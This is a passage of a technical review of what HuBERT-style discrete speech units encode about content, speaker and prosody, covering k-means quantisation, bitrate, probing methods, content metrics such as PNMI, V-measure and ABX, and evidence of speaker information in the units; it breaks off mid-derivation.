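# What discrete self-supervised speech units encode about content, speaker and prosody

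## How speech is turned into discrete units

A discrete speech unit is an integer that stands for one short stretch of recorded speech, usually 20 milliseconds. A neural network converts the recording into a series of vectors, and a clustering step then replaces each vector with the number of its cluster. Ten seconds of speech become a sequence of 500 integers, which a language model can process much as it processes text.

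In *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (2021), Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues treated such strings as "pseudo-text". They trained a language model on the units, without transcripts, and turned its output back into sound. Engineers now use units in text-to-speech, speech translation and spoken dialogue systems. Many of these units come from HuBERT, a network published in 2021. In *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026), Zhong, Wang and colleagues point to 19 systems whose speech tokenisers still use HuBERT (in its original form or tuned for speech recognition) or the speech recogniser Whisper.

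### What a spoken sentence contains

Suppose a woman says "The first train leaves at nine" to someone who thought it left at ten. The content of her utterance is the words and the speech sounds that make them up, which a transcript would record. Speaker information is whatever would let a friend recognise her on the phone, such as her timbre and typical pitch. Prosody is the way pitch, loudness and timing vary over the utterance. She says "nine" louder and higher than the other words, so her listener understands that she is correcting the time. The physical correlate of pitch is the fundamental frequency, or F0, the rate at which her vocal folds vibrate.

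These categories overlap. Her average F0 helps to identify her and the rise on "nine" is prosody, but a single F0 value in the middle of the word reflects both. Accent involves both content and speaker. A Scottish speaker pronounces the r in "first" and a southern English speaker does not, which is a difference in speech sounds that also tells a listener something about the speaker. Zhong and colleagues found that "first" was among the words that best separate British and Irish accents.

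Mohamed, Lee and colleagues observed in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) that a speech recogniser needs the content and should ignore the voice, while a speaker recogniser needs the reverse. Anyone choosing units for a system therefore has to know what information those units preserve.

### How HuBERT learns from unlabelled speech

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) is a self-supervised model, which means it learns from untranscribed recordings, using labels that its designers derive from the audio itself. Its input is a waveform of 16,000 samples a second. Seven convolutional layers, with strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, shorten the waveform by a factor of 320, producing one vector for every 320 samples. Each 20-millisecond step is called a frame, and there are 50 frames a second. At this stage, each vector reflects only 25 milliseconds of sound, according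 to *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026).

The frames then pass through a transformer, a network whose layers can update each frame's vector using information from every other frame. HuBERT Base has 12 such layers and vectors of 768 numbers; HuBERT Large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Because a frame's vector can depend on the whole recording from the first layer onwards, the integer that later represents 20 milliseconds of the [f] in "first" may also reflect the vowel that follows, the sentence's intonation or the speaker's voice.

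During training, the program picks 8% of the frames at random as starting points and hides ten consecutive frames (200 milliseconds) beginning at each one. These spans can overlap, so about 57% of all frames end up hidden (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The transformer then uses the visible frames to predict a label from a fixed list for each hidden frame.

The labels come from clustering. In the first round, Hsu and colleagues describe each frame by its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the shape of the sound spectrum. Thirteen coefficients, with their first and second rates of change, give 39 numbers per frame. The k-means algorithm sorts the frames into 100 groups, and each frame's group number serves as its label. In the second round, they cluster the output of the trained network's sixth layer into 500 groups and train a new network on those labels, which match speech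 sounds far better than the first set did. HuBERT Large learns from labels made by clustering the output of layer 9 of the second-round Base model. Within each round, the clustering is finished before training starts, and the labels then stay fixed. Yeh, Bell and Tang criticise this separation in *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding* (2026) as a likely source of suboptimal results.

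Using 100 MFCC clusters as labels, Hsu and colleagues trained one network to predict the labels of hidden frames only and another to predict those of visible frames only. In later speech recognition, the first had a word error rate (the share of words recognised wrongly) of 17.9%, and the second 96.4%. A network that can see a frame merely learns to imitate the clustering, but to fill the gap in "the first tr... leaves at nine" it has to learn something about how English sounds and words follow one another. This is the usual explanation for why HuBERT's features carry so much content.

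The training objective has no term that penalises speaker information. A voice that stays constant through a recording could even help the model predict the right cluster when two speakers' versions of the same sound fall into different clusters.

### Extracting the units

The cluster labels that HuBERT learns from are not the units that people later use. The finished model outputs only continuous features, that is, vectors of ordinary real numbers. Turning these into integers takes a separate step of quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry of a finite codebook. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, describe the common procedure, which goes like this:

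1. Run a collection of recordings through the frozen model and save the vectors from one chosen layer.
2. Run k-means on those vectors to find K centroids, each of which is the average of the vectors in its cluster. K is the codebook size.
3. For a new recording, replace every frame with the index of the nearest centroid.
4. Optionally, collapse runs of the same index into one.

Write h_t for the vector at frame t and c_k for centroid k. The k-means objective is to place the centroids so that the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centroid is as small as possible:

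$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K}\ \sum_t\ \min_{k}\ \lVert h_t - c_k \rVert^2$$

The algorithm alternates between two operations until nothing changes much: it assigns each vector to its nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the mean of its vectors. The unit for frame t is the winning index,

$$z_t = \arg\min_k\ \lVert h_t - c_k \rVert^2$$

and the part of the vector that the centroid fails to capture, h_t minus its centroid, is the residual.

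This objective measures only distances between vectors and makes no reference to speech sounds, voices or pitch. Directions in which the vectors vary widely therefore influence the clusters more than directions in which they vary little, so rescaling the features can change what the units represent. In *AudioLM* (2022), which describes a system for generating audio, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues found that giving every dimension the same variance before clustering made the units separate speech sounds significantly better.

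Many later projects copied the method of Lakhotia and colleagues, who took features from layer 6 of HuBERT Base, fitted k-means on about 100 hours of clean read English from the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech, and tried codebooks of 50, 100 and 200 units. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* that developers choose the model, layer and number of clusters heuristically, because they do the clustering before training the system that will use the units.

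The optional last step, deduplication, replaces each run of identical units with a single unit. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (Sicherman and Adi, 2023) gives the example 12, 12, 25, 31, 31, 31, which becomes 12, 25, 31. The three units originally lasted 2, 1 and 3 frames, or 40, 20 and 60 milliseconds. Lakhotia and colleagues found that their language model worked better on the shorter strings, perhaps because more speech then fits into its limited context. But deduplication discards the timing unless the user stores the durations separately. If the woman from Glasgow lengthens the vowel of "nine" and its unit simply repeats, the deduplicated string doesn't show the lengthening.

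### How much a string of units can hold

With K = 100, each unit can carry at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, or about 332 bits a second at 50 frames a second. Before quantisation, HuBERT Base represents each frame with 768 32-bit numbers, which take up 24,576 bits per frame and about 1.2 million bits a second. This last figure measures storage and overstates the information, because it is almost five times the bit rate of a 16-bit waveform sampled at 16 kHz (256,000 bits a second), and no computation on a recording can add information about what was in it. The units' maximum bit rate is nearly 800 times lower than the waveform's.

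Published bitrates for the same units vary with how the bits are counted. In *Speech Resynthesis from Discrete Disentangled Self-Supervised Representations*, Polyak, Adi and colleagues (2021) give 350 bits a second for K = 100, because they round up to a whole number of bits per unit, which is seven. Lakhotia and colleagues report 168.1 bits a second for a codebook of the same size. They measure the entropy of the unit sequence, which is below the maximum whenever some units are more common than others or easy to predict.

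The bitrate ceiling limits how much information the units can carry but does not determine which information is lost. By a rough estimate, people produce perhaps 10 to 15 speech sounds a second, and English has about 40 of them, so spelling out the sounds takes at most 15 × log₂ 40 ≈ 80 bits a second. Identifying one speaker out of a thousand takes 10 bits, once per recording. A three-second string has a capacity of nearly 1,000 bits, of which the sounds would need no more than 240 and the speaker's identity 10. Most of the acoustic detail must therefore be discarded, but there is easily enough room to keep the speaker's identity.

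Whether the units encode speaker information in practice depends on where the centroids fall. If one centroid lies among women's [s] sounds and another among men's, the unit assigned to each [s] indicates the speaker's sex. A larger codebook leaves more room for such splits.

### Units and codec tokens

Neural codecs such as SoundStream and EnCodec also turn speech into integers, but they are designed to reproduce the original waveform. Each consists of an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder, trained together for this purpose. The quantiser usually applies residual vector quantisation (RVQ), which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a first codebook, does the same to the residual with a second codebook, and so on, each step adding finer detail. With 50 frames a second and four codebooks of 1,024 entries (10 bits per index), SoundStream produces 50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000 bits a second.

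Borsos and colleagues compared SoundStream's tokens with tokens they clustered from w2v-BERT, a self-supervised model that AudioLM uses much as other systems use HuBERT. In one test, they measured how often a recording of a syllable such as "bit" was closer to a recording of "bet" than to another recording of "bit"; guessing would give 50% errors. In the other, they trained a decoder to rebuild the audio from the tokens and used software to estimate how similar the result sounded to the original.

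| Tokens | Bits per second | Sound confusions, same speaker (%) | Sound confusions, across speakers (%) | Reconstruction score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered w2v-BERT | 250 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Clustered w2v-BERT | 6,000 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| SoundStream | 2,000 | 22.4 | 28.7 | 3.3 |
| SoundStream | 6,000 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 3.9 |

In the two rows at 6,000 bits a second, the clustered tokens distinguish speech sounds well but reconstruct the audio poorly, and the codec tokens do the reverse. Bitrate alone explains little of this difference, much of which comes from how the model that supplies the vectors was trained. AudioLM uses both kinds, generating the clustered tokens first and then the codec tokens, which add the voice and the recording conditions.

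Borsos and colleagues called the codec tokens "acoustic" and the clustered tokens "semantic", and others adopted the names. Many researchers dislike "semantic" because it suggests meaning. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models mainly represent meaning. They compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with near-synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every layer of every model they tested, including HuBERT, the words that sound alike were closer together. Near-synonyms were still closer than random pairs, so the models do represent some meaning. The study measured continuous features, but k-means uses distances between those features to form the discrete units, so the finding is relevant to the units too.

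Zhong and colleagues call the term "semantic" tokens "a severe misnomer". Guo and colleagues keep the word for consistency with earlier work, and define semantic tokens as those whose main purpose is not reconstruction. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) uses "phonetic tokens", which is closer to the evidence but also names the tokens after what people expect to find in them. "Discrete unit" avoids this problem because it refers only to how the integers are produced.

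### Probes, chance and accessible information

A person cannot identify the speaker or the intonation by reading a sequence of units such as 12, 25, 31. Researchers therefore usually train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts some property from the units while the model and the codebook stay frozen. If the probe can identify the speakers of recordings it was not trained on, the units carry speaker information.

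Probes differ in capacity, so they can give different results for the same units. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), the probe receives a histogram of how often each unit occurs, which discards their order. Sicherman and Adi feed the sequence of units to a small transformer. *Beyond Fixed Frames* (2026) uses a two-layer recurrent network with 512-dimensional states, which also takes account of order.

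A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level. With 40 equally frequent speakers, guessing is right 2.5% of the time, so 30% accuracy indicates plenty of speaker information even though the probe is usually wrong. In speaker verification, the task is to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. Researchers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-accept and false-reject rates are equal. Chance on this measure is 50%. Running the same probe on the continuous features also helps, because it shows how well the probe can do before quantisation.

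A probe that clearly beats chance on new recordings shows that the information is present in the units, but a failed probe shows only that this particular probe could not extract it. For example, two speakers might use the same units equally often but in different orders. A histogram of the units would be the same for both speakers, while a sequence model might be able to tell them apart. Accessible information is what a probe of stated strength can extract, which may be less than all that is present.

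Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, trained probes to identify the speech sound in each frame. The error rate was 37.3% with a log-mel spectrogram, a detailed record of the energy at each frequency, and 7.3% with the ninth layer of HuBERT. HuBERT's only input was the recording, but it had combined information from neighbouring frames into a form that a modest classifier could use.

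### A common design assumption

Many systems assume that discrete units keep the content of speech and drop the speaker's voice. Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022) proposed this in *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* to explain why units help language models. They trained models on speech features and tested whether the models could tell real words from invented ones, such as "brick" from "blick". The best model with discrete input scored 80.0%, while the best with continuous input from the same layer scored 60.6%. They concluded that discretisation removes "linguistically irrelevant information", including speaker identity and background noise.

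That evidence is indirect because the score measures how well a language model performs, not whether speaker information is present. In the same study, the score rose to 77.2% when the continuous input came from a lower layer than the prediction targets. Much of the original gap may instead have arisen because taking the input and targets from the same layer made the training task too easy.

Polyak and colleagues introduced a design, later adopted by others, that synthesises speech from three separate inputs: HuBERT units for the content, a coded F0 track for the pitch, and a single vector for the speaker. This division makes most sense if the units hold little information about pitch or speaker. This view of the units is still current. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) cites Polyak and colleagues in support of discretising features to obtain content "devoid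 of speaking-style or speaker information", and *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* (2026) describes discrete tokens as able to separate out speaker characteristics.

Direct measurements cast doubt on the rule that discrete units keep content and discard speaker information. Yeh and Tang found speaker information in HuBERT units and phonetic information in the residual that k-means discards, so quantization does not cleanly separate the two. Onda and colleagues wrote that the removal of speaker information had "often been assumed without sufficient verification". In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, histograms of HuBERT units identified speakers better than histograms of EnCodec tokens, although a codec has to reproduce the voice. A probe that ignores token order may suit one kind of token better than the other, and the paper cautions against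 reading the result as a ranking of codecs, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the units have lost the voice. The dispute is mostly about speaker information. Hardly anyone doubts that the units keep content, though how much they keep, and in what form, varies with the layer and the number of clusters, K.

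## Testing the units for content

Content is the easiest property to test because the correct answers are available from a phonetic transcript. Researchers line up the units with a transcript that marks where each speech sound, or phone, begins and ends. For TIMIT, a corpus of 630 American speakers reading ten sentences each, phoneticians checked these times by hand. For larger corpora such as LibriSpeech, researchers use forced alignment, in which they give a speech recogniser the words and it estimates only the times. Every 20-millisecond frame then has two labels, a phone and a unit, and researchers measure how well the unit predicts the phone.

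### Purity, PNMI and V-measure

Take 100 frames, half of them [f] and half [s], and a codebook of three units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames of [f] | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Frames of [s] | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Phone purity is the share of frames labeled correctly if we assign each unit its most frequent phone. Units 1 and 3 each give 40 correct frames, and unit 2 gives 10 out of 20, whichever phone we assign it. Phone purity is therefore 90/100 = 0.90. Cluster purity is the share of frames that fall into their phone's most frequent unit, which is 80/100 = 0.80.

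Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears for someone who knows the unit. If Y is the phone and Z the unit, and H is entropy in bits,

$$\mathrm{PNMI} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid Z)}{H(Y)}$$

Two equally common phones have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing that a frame belongs to unit 1 or 3 removes all of this uncertainty. Knowing that it belongs to unit 2 removes none, but unit 2 covers only 20% of the frames, so on average 0.2 bits remain and PNMI is 0.80. Unlike purity, PNMI is always 0 when the units carry no information about the phones. A single unit covering all 100 frames would have a PNMI of 0 but a purity of 0.50.

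V-measure also takes account of how many bits the units use up:

$$V = \frac{2\,I(Y;Z)}{H(Y)+H(Z)}$$

In the example the units' own entropy H(Z) is 1.52 bits, so V = 1.6/2.52 ≈ 0.63. Papers often multiply it by 100.

The difference matters when K grows. If each of the 100 frames had its own unit, purity and PNMI would both be a perfect 1, although the units would be useless because none would recur. Cluster purity would drop to 0.02 and V-measure to 0.26.

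### The ABX test

ABX, the kind of test that Borsos and colleagues ran with "bit" and "bet", needs no mapping from units to phones. A and X are recordings of the same three-phone sequence, such as "bag", and B is a recording of a sequence that differs in one phone, such as "beg". The system makes an error if its representation of X is closer to B than to A. In the within-speaker version, one person utters all three. In the across-speaker version, X comes from a different speaker than A and B, so the test also penalises representations that change with the voice.

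Continuous features can be closer together or farther apart, but unit numbers only match or differ, so unit 12 is no nearer to unit 13 than to unit 90. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark discussed below, describes ABX on units as having a hard threshold, since two utterances of "bag" have to produce the same unit sequence. ABX therefore penalizes harmless variation between two units that both represent [a].

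The standard test also does not measure whether a sound is represented consistently across contexts. A, B and X share the same neighbouring sounds, so a system can score well even if it gives the vowels of "bag" and "cat" unrelated units. A phonemic transcript would use one symbol for both. Hallap, Dupoux and Dunbar (2022), in *Evaluating context-invariance in unsupervised speech representations*, argued that this consistency is a critical property of a transcript and that benchmarks should measure it.

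### How HuBERT's units score

Hsu and colleagues used purity and PNMI to judge the clusters from which HuBERT learns. With 100 clusters on LibriSpeech, MFCCs had a PNMI of about 0.25 and the sixth layer of the first-round network had 0.575. With 500 clusters, that layer scored 0.686. In a separate comparison, also with 500 clusters, the same layer scored 0.637 and the ninth layer of the second-round network scored 0.704. The two 500-cluster scores for the first-round network differ by about 0.05, so a gap of that size between papers is weak evidence of a real difference.

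For comparison, the labels of a supervised system with 8,976 classes scored 0.809. Even these fall well short of 1, perhaps partly because the classes come from letters.

The clustering is fairly reproducible. Hsu and colleagues ran k-means ten times in each condition, and the standard deviation of PNMI never exceeded 0.012. Fitting the centroids on 100 hours of speech instead of one hour improved PNMI by at most 0.012. If PNMI is poor, it makes sense to check the features before collecting more speech for the clustering.

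Sicherman and Adi varied K over a wider range. They fitted k-means on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and compared the units with TIMIT's phone labels. They tested both HuBERT and contrastive predictive coding (CPC), an earlier self-supervised method that trains a network to pick the true upcoming frame from a set of decoys.

| Features | K | Phoneme V-measure | ABX error, same speaker (%) | ABX error, across speakers (%) |
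|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 50 | 42.5 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| HuBERT | 100 | 45.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| HuBERT | 200 | 46.6 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| HuBERT | 2,000 | 43.3 | – | – |
| CPC | 50 | 47.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| CPC | 100 | 48.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| CPC | 200 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| CPC | 2,000 | 44.1 | – | – |
| MFCC | 50 | 8.6 | – | – |
| MFCC | 100 | 8.7 | – | – |
| MFCC | 200 | 9.0 | – | – |

HuBERT's V-measure for phones is about five times that of the MFCC clusters. It is also far above HuBERT's V-measure for speaker identity, which is at most 5.2. CPC does slightly better than HuBERT on phones in every row, but its units also carry more speaker information.

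HuBERT's V-measure rises up to K = 200 and is lower at 2,000, while CPC's peaks at K = 100. Sicherman and Adi attribute the drop to redundancy. HuBERT's vectors depend on context, so the same vowel may fall in one cluster in "nine" and another in "time". Splitting a phone this way increases H(Z) but adds little information about the phone.

By a rough estimate, 2,000 units contain more phonetic information than 200, despite their lower V-measure. If the phone labels have an entropy of about 5 bits and speakers use all the units about equally often, solving the formula for I gives a PNMI of roughly 0.45, 0.53, 0.59 and 0.69 for HuBERT's four codebook sizes. The phonetic information grows more slowly than the number of bits the units take up. A language model has to predict those extra bits, so the lower V-measure is still a drawback for some uses.

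Under the same assumptions, the other study's PNMI of 0.255 for 100 MFCC clusters would correspond to a V-measure of about 22, but Sicherman and Adi report 8.7. The two studies use different recordings, and their phone labels or MFCC settings may also differ, so a V-measure from one paper doesn't reliably predict the PNMI in another.

Sicherman and Adi had two further reasons to suspect redundancy. When they rebuilt speech from stored snippets of sound, choosing each snippet by the neighbouring units as well as the current one made the result far more intelligible. They also fitted 2,000 clusters and merged them into fewer units. With 200 HuBERT units, merging by a second round of k-means over the centroids cut the across-speaker ABX error from 7.5% to 6.4%. Another method, which favoured merging units that tended to replace one another when the speech was resynthesised and encoded again,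 lowered it to 6.1%. But merging can go too far, and with 50 CPC units the same method raised the error from 7.8% to 10.6%.

### What a single unit corresponds to

Most of the evidence suggests that units correspond to something smaller than phonemes, the contrasting sound categories of a language, although people often describe them as phoneme-like. In *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022) examined HuBERT units one class of sounds at a time and concluded that they match sub-phonetic events. For example, the [t] that begins "train" consists of a silence, while the tongue blocks the air, followed by a burst of noise. HuBERT tends to represent the closure and release of such a sound with different units in sequence.

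Cluster purity can therefore be low even when the units are reliable. If every [t] consisted of one closure frame and one release frame, and each had its own perfectly reliable unit, cluster purity for [t] would be only 0.5.

Some sounds are spread over many more units than others. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) counted how often each TIMIT phone coincided with each code of two wav2vec models, relatives of HuBERT that learn their own codebooks during training. They computed the entropy of each phone's distribution over the 640 codes. No phone had an entropy of zero, so every phone coincided with more than one code.

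In the English model, vowels averaged 4.28 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 19 codes, and consonants averaged 3.78 bits, or about 14 codes. Among the consonants, nasals varied most. Affricates, such as the first sound of "cheese", varied least, at 3.33 bits (about 10 codes). Voicing also made a difference, with [v] at 4.40 bits and [f] at 3.41. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that this is because the low-frequency energy of voiced sounds varies between speakers. The phones ranked in much the same order in the multilingual model (r = 0.92). These codes come from trained quantisers, and phones may spread differently over k-means units from HuBERT.

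Units can capture a phone well even when it is spread widely across them. A vowel could, for example, occupy 19 units that no other sound uses. Confusion arises when two phones share units. Abdullah and colleagues measured this overlap and found that [k] was the closest neighbour of [g], and that the other plosives also paired with their voiced or voiceless counterparts, [t] with [d] and [p] with [b]. The distance between two phones' code distributions correlated with the number of phonetic features on which the phones differ, at about 0.8 for vowels but only about 0.45 for consonants. Pairs that differ only in voicing are a sensible first place to look for confusions in a new set of units.

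The additional units in a larger codebook still seem to correspond to particular sounds. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) aligned LibriSpeech phones with clusters from WavLM, a model trained much like HuBERT. With more clusters, each phone had a more specific set of units, and these were not scattered across unrelated sounds.

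It is harder to tell whether units follow the sound or the phoneme. The p of "speak" lacks the puff of air that follows the p of "peak", and acoustically it resembles the b of "beak", yet English speakers count it as a p. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, trained linear classifiers on HuBERT Base to group these consonants either by puff of air or by phoneme. The classifiers recovered both groupings almost perfectly from the transformer layers.

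Martin and colleagues then kept only the 16 directions along which the features vary most. The phonemic grouping now fit the features better in early transformer layers, and the fit of the phonetic grouping improved relative to it in later layers. They did not test discrete units, but k-means is also most sensitive to directions of large variance. The result with 16 directions is therefore probably the better guide to what units would keep, and it suggests that the choice of layer could matter for such contrasts.

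### Phone classes and the language spoken

Clustering can also be tested with a probe that learns which units belong together. In *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations*, De Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues (2022) trained CPC models on 3,200 hours of English, French or both. For each phone in volunteers' recordings, they used logistic regression to predict the phone's class (one of eight, such as vowel, nasal or plosive), the language and the speaker's gender. The input was either the average of the phone's continuous vectors or the proportion of each unit in the phone.

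| Model and input | Phone class error (%) | Language error (%) | Gender error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76 | 50 | 50 |
| English model, continuous | 17.6 | 21.7 | 5.8 |
| English model, K = 50 | 29.3 | 40.7 | 22.6 |
| English model, K = 200 | 27.1 | 37.2 | 14.4 |
| Bilingual model, continuous | 15.7 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Bilingual model, K = 50 | 30.7 | 25.8 | 22.1 |
| Bilingual model, K = 200 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 12.9 |

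Units lose some information of every kind, but a probe can still predict phone classes from them well above chance. With units from the bilingual model, a probe given only one phone at a time can also predict whether it comes from an English or a French recording, and is right about three times out of four. The probe is much less reliable with the English model's units.

Increasing the number of units from 50 to 200 barely changes the English model's phone class error but reduces its gender error by more than a third. The added units in this model encode differences between voices more than differences between broad classes of sound. The eight phone classes are coarse, however, so more units might still help separate [f] from [s].

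These units look much worse on ABX than with a probe. Within-speaker errors were 17% to 20% for the monolingual models and about 25% for the bilingual one, no better than the 17% for plain MFCC vectors. The continuous CPC features had errors of only 10% to 12%. Much of the contrast between ABX and probe results may arise because a probe can learn that three different units all indicate a vowel, while ABX involves no such learning. Sicherman and Adi's CPC units had within-speaker errors below 6% on cleaner audiobook recordings, so an ABX score needs a baseline from the same recordings.

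### Words and meaning

A string of units that identifies the phones also identifies most words, since few words sound exactly alike. To show that units represent more about words than their sound, or that they represent meaning, an experiment has to separate the words from their sound.

The best-known attempt is Choi and colleagues' 2024 comparison of near-homophones and synonyms, described above. Choi and colleagues also questioned a standard piece of evidence for meaning, intent classification, in which a system hears a command, such as a request to turn on the lights, and picks the intended action from a list. Classifiers on frozen self-supervised features had exceeded 99% accuracy on Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset with 31 intents. When Choi and colleagues replaced the speech with counts of each word in the command, with no information about the words' meanings, a decision tree reached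 100%, so high accuracy on that dataset requires only word identity.

Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, object to the word-pair comparison itself. Cosine similarity depends on every direction in the feature space, so it can miss information that occupies only a few. They trained a linear probe to identify the word, out of 8,217, from a single frame of continuous features. In layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT Base, its accuracy was somewhat above 90%.

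Next they removed phonetic information, roughly by subtracting the average vector of each phone. In layer 9, this cut a phone probe's accuracy from 86% to 28% but hardly changed the word probe's. They then subtracted averages for sequences of three phones. Accuracy on words of three to six phones fell substantially but stayed well above what guessing from the three phones alone would achieve. So a frame in the middle of a long word carries information about which word it belongs to, beyond what the sounds immediately around it provide. The experiment doesn't show whether any of this information is about meaning.

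The two results can be reconciled for discrete units. Huo and Dunbar are right that a distance can miss information, but k-means forms units from distances, so the units are likely to lose that information too. Their clustering experiment supports this. They used layer 9 of HuBERT to cut speech into word-like segments and cluster them. Subtracting the phone averages made the segments within a cluster more alike phonetically, lowering their average normalised edit distance (the share of phones in which two segments differ) from 0.508 to 0.463. The phone information had been partly masking the words. The method requires phone labels, so it is more useful for explaining the features than for solving the practical problem.

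In *Unsupervised Lexicon Learning from Speech is Limited by Representations Rather than Clustering*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025) tested how well unit strings identify words. They gave their system 5.4 hours of LibriSpeech with the true word boundaries and had it sort the spoken words into about 8,000 groups, the true number of different words. One version compared strings of units (K = 500, from WavLM Large) by edit distance, and another compared averaged continuous features. Word purity, the share of spoken words that match the majority word of their group, was 83.0% with units and 89.6% with continuous features. The average phonetic differences within groups were 7.9% and 6.7%, respectively.

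To find the source of the remaining errors, Slabbert and colleagues started the unit-based system from a perfect grouping, but purity fell back to 83.6%. When they instead gave all utterances of a word the same unit string, purity rose to 100%. The errors therefore arise because the strings vary too much between utterances of the same word. An 83% purity still means that units identify spoken words quite well, given the word boundaries. It doesn't measure whether units capture similarities in meaning, such as between "dog" and "puppy".

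The most recent measurements of meaning are in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the word-pair comparison with four codecs: EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and the MiMo-Audio tokeniser. In all four, words that sound alike were closer together than words with similar meanings. Mimi's result is the most relevant to HuBERT-style units because its designers trained its first codebook to imitate WavLM and called the outcome "semantic". Shi and colleagues compared that codebook with MRI scans of speakers' vocal tracts and found that imitating WavLM had added a good deal of phonetic information.

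Another test measured how closely the relations between spoken words in a codec's space resemble the relations between the same words as text, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122. Shuffling the pairs, so that each spoken word was paired with the wrong text, lowered these scores by only 0.087 and 0.054, so most of each score did not depend on the particular words. MiMo scored low even though its training included speech recognition jointly with a language model.

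No comparable test has found substantial lexical meaning in k-means units. A designer who needs word meaning should expect the language model to learn it from sequences of units, as a text model learns it from sequences of letters.

### When a content score misleads

The simplest way to raise the score is to increase K. In Hsu and colleagues' MFCC clusters, increasing K from 100 to 500 raised phone purity from 0.335 to 0.356 but lowered cluster purity from 0.099 to 0.031. Poli and colleagues therefore fix K at 256 for the main track of DiscoPhon. Where K has to vary, it helps to report V-measure beside PNMI, and to choose each unit's phone on one set of recordings and score it on another. A unit that occurred only once in the first set then gets no credit for that occurrence.

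A string of units can also be unusable as a transcript without this showing in its frame-level scores. DiscoPhon tests models on 12 languages absent from their training data, and converts their units into phones to compute a phone error rate. Two versions of SpidR, a self-supervised model intended to make phonetic information more accessible than HuBERT does, had nearly the same PNMI on the six test languages (58.6% and 58.1%), but their phone error rates were 84.8% and 64.5%. HuBERT trained on 20 European languages had a PNMI of 49.5% and a phone error rate of 127%.

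A phone error rate can exceed 100% because inserted phones count as errors. If the unit switches briefly to another and back in the middle of a vowel, one sound becomes three, although most of its frames still have the right label. A high PNMI with a high phone error rate usually indicates these brief switches, and smoothing the units over time may remove them.

Units also encode content poorly in languages the model wasn't trained on. Ten hours of further training on the target language improved that same HuBERT to a PNMI of 57.6% and an error rate of 98%. When Slabbert and colleagues applied WavLM, trained only on English, to Mandarin words, the average phonetic difference within groups was 43.4%, compared with 4.9% for a HuBERT trained on Mandarin. Both systems used continuous features, so the loss of phonetic information occurs before clustering into units.

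The V-measure in that experiment hardly reflected the problem. The English model scored 88.5% on Mandarin, close to its 90.3% on English. The two and a half hours of Mandarin data contained nearly 9,000 different words, so most words occurred only a few times. This probably keeps V-measure high however poor the groups are.

Finally, the phone labels may be wrong. Huo and Dunbar give the average phone length as about 65 milliseconds, just over three frames. If every boundary in the transcript is one frame late, about 30% of the frames carry the wrong phone, and perfect units would have a purity of about 0.7. Shifting the labels by a frame or two in each direction and recomputing the score reveals such an error.

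A wrong pronunciation in the aligner's dictionary is harder to detect. DiscoPhon's labels, like those of most large corpora, reflect standard pronunciations. If the dictionary follows southern English pronunciation, it has no [r] in "first", and units that correctly encode the Glaswegian speaker's [r] will count as errors.

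## Testing the units for speaker identity and accent

Measurements of speaker information in HuBERT units seem to contradict one another. On LibriSpeech, Sicherman and Adi found a V-measure between units and speakers of 0.73 with 50 units and 5.15 with 2,000, where 100 is a perfect match. By that measure, the units carry almost no information about the speaker. But when they gave a probe all the units of an utterance, it identified the speaker 30% of the time with 50 units, 48% with 100 and 65% with 200, compared with 2.5% for guessing among 40 speakers.

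The two results are compatible because V-measure scores one frame at a time, while the probe uses the whole utterance. Very weak speaker information in each frame can be enough to identify someone when it is combined across several hundred frames.

### How weak hints add up

The V-measure for speakers uses the same formula as the one for phones, with the speaker S in place of the phone. Solving it for the information that a unit Z carries about the speaker gives

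$$I(S;Z) = V\cdot\frac{H(S)+H(Z)}{2}$$

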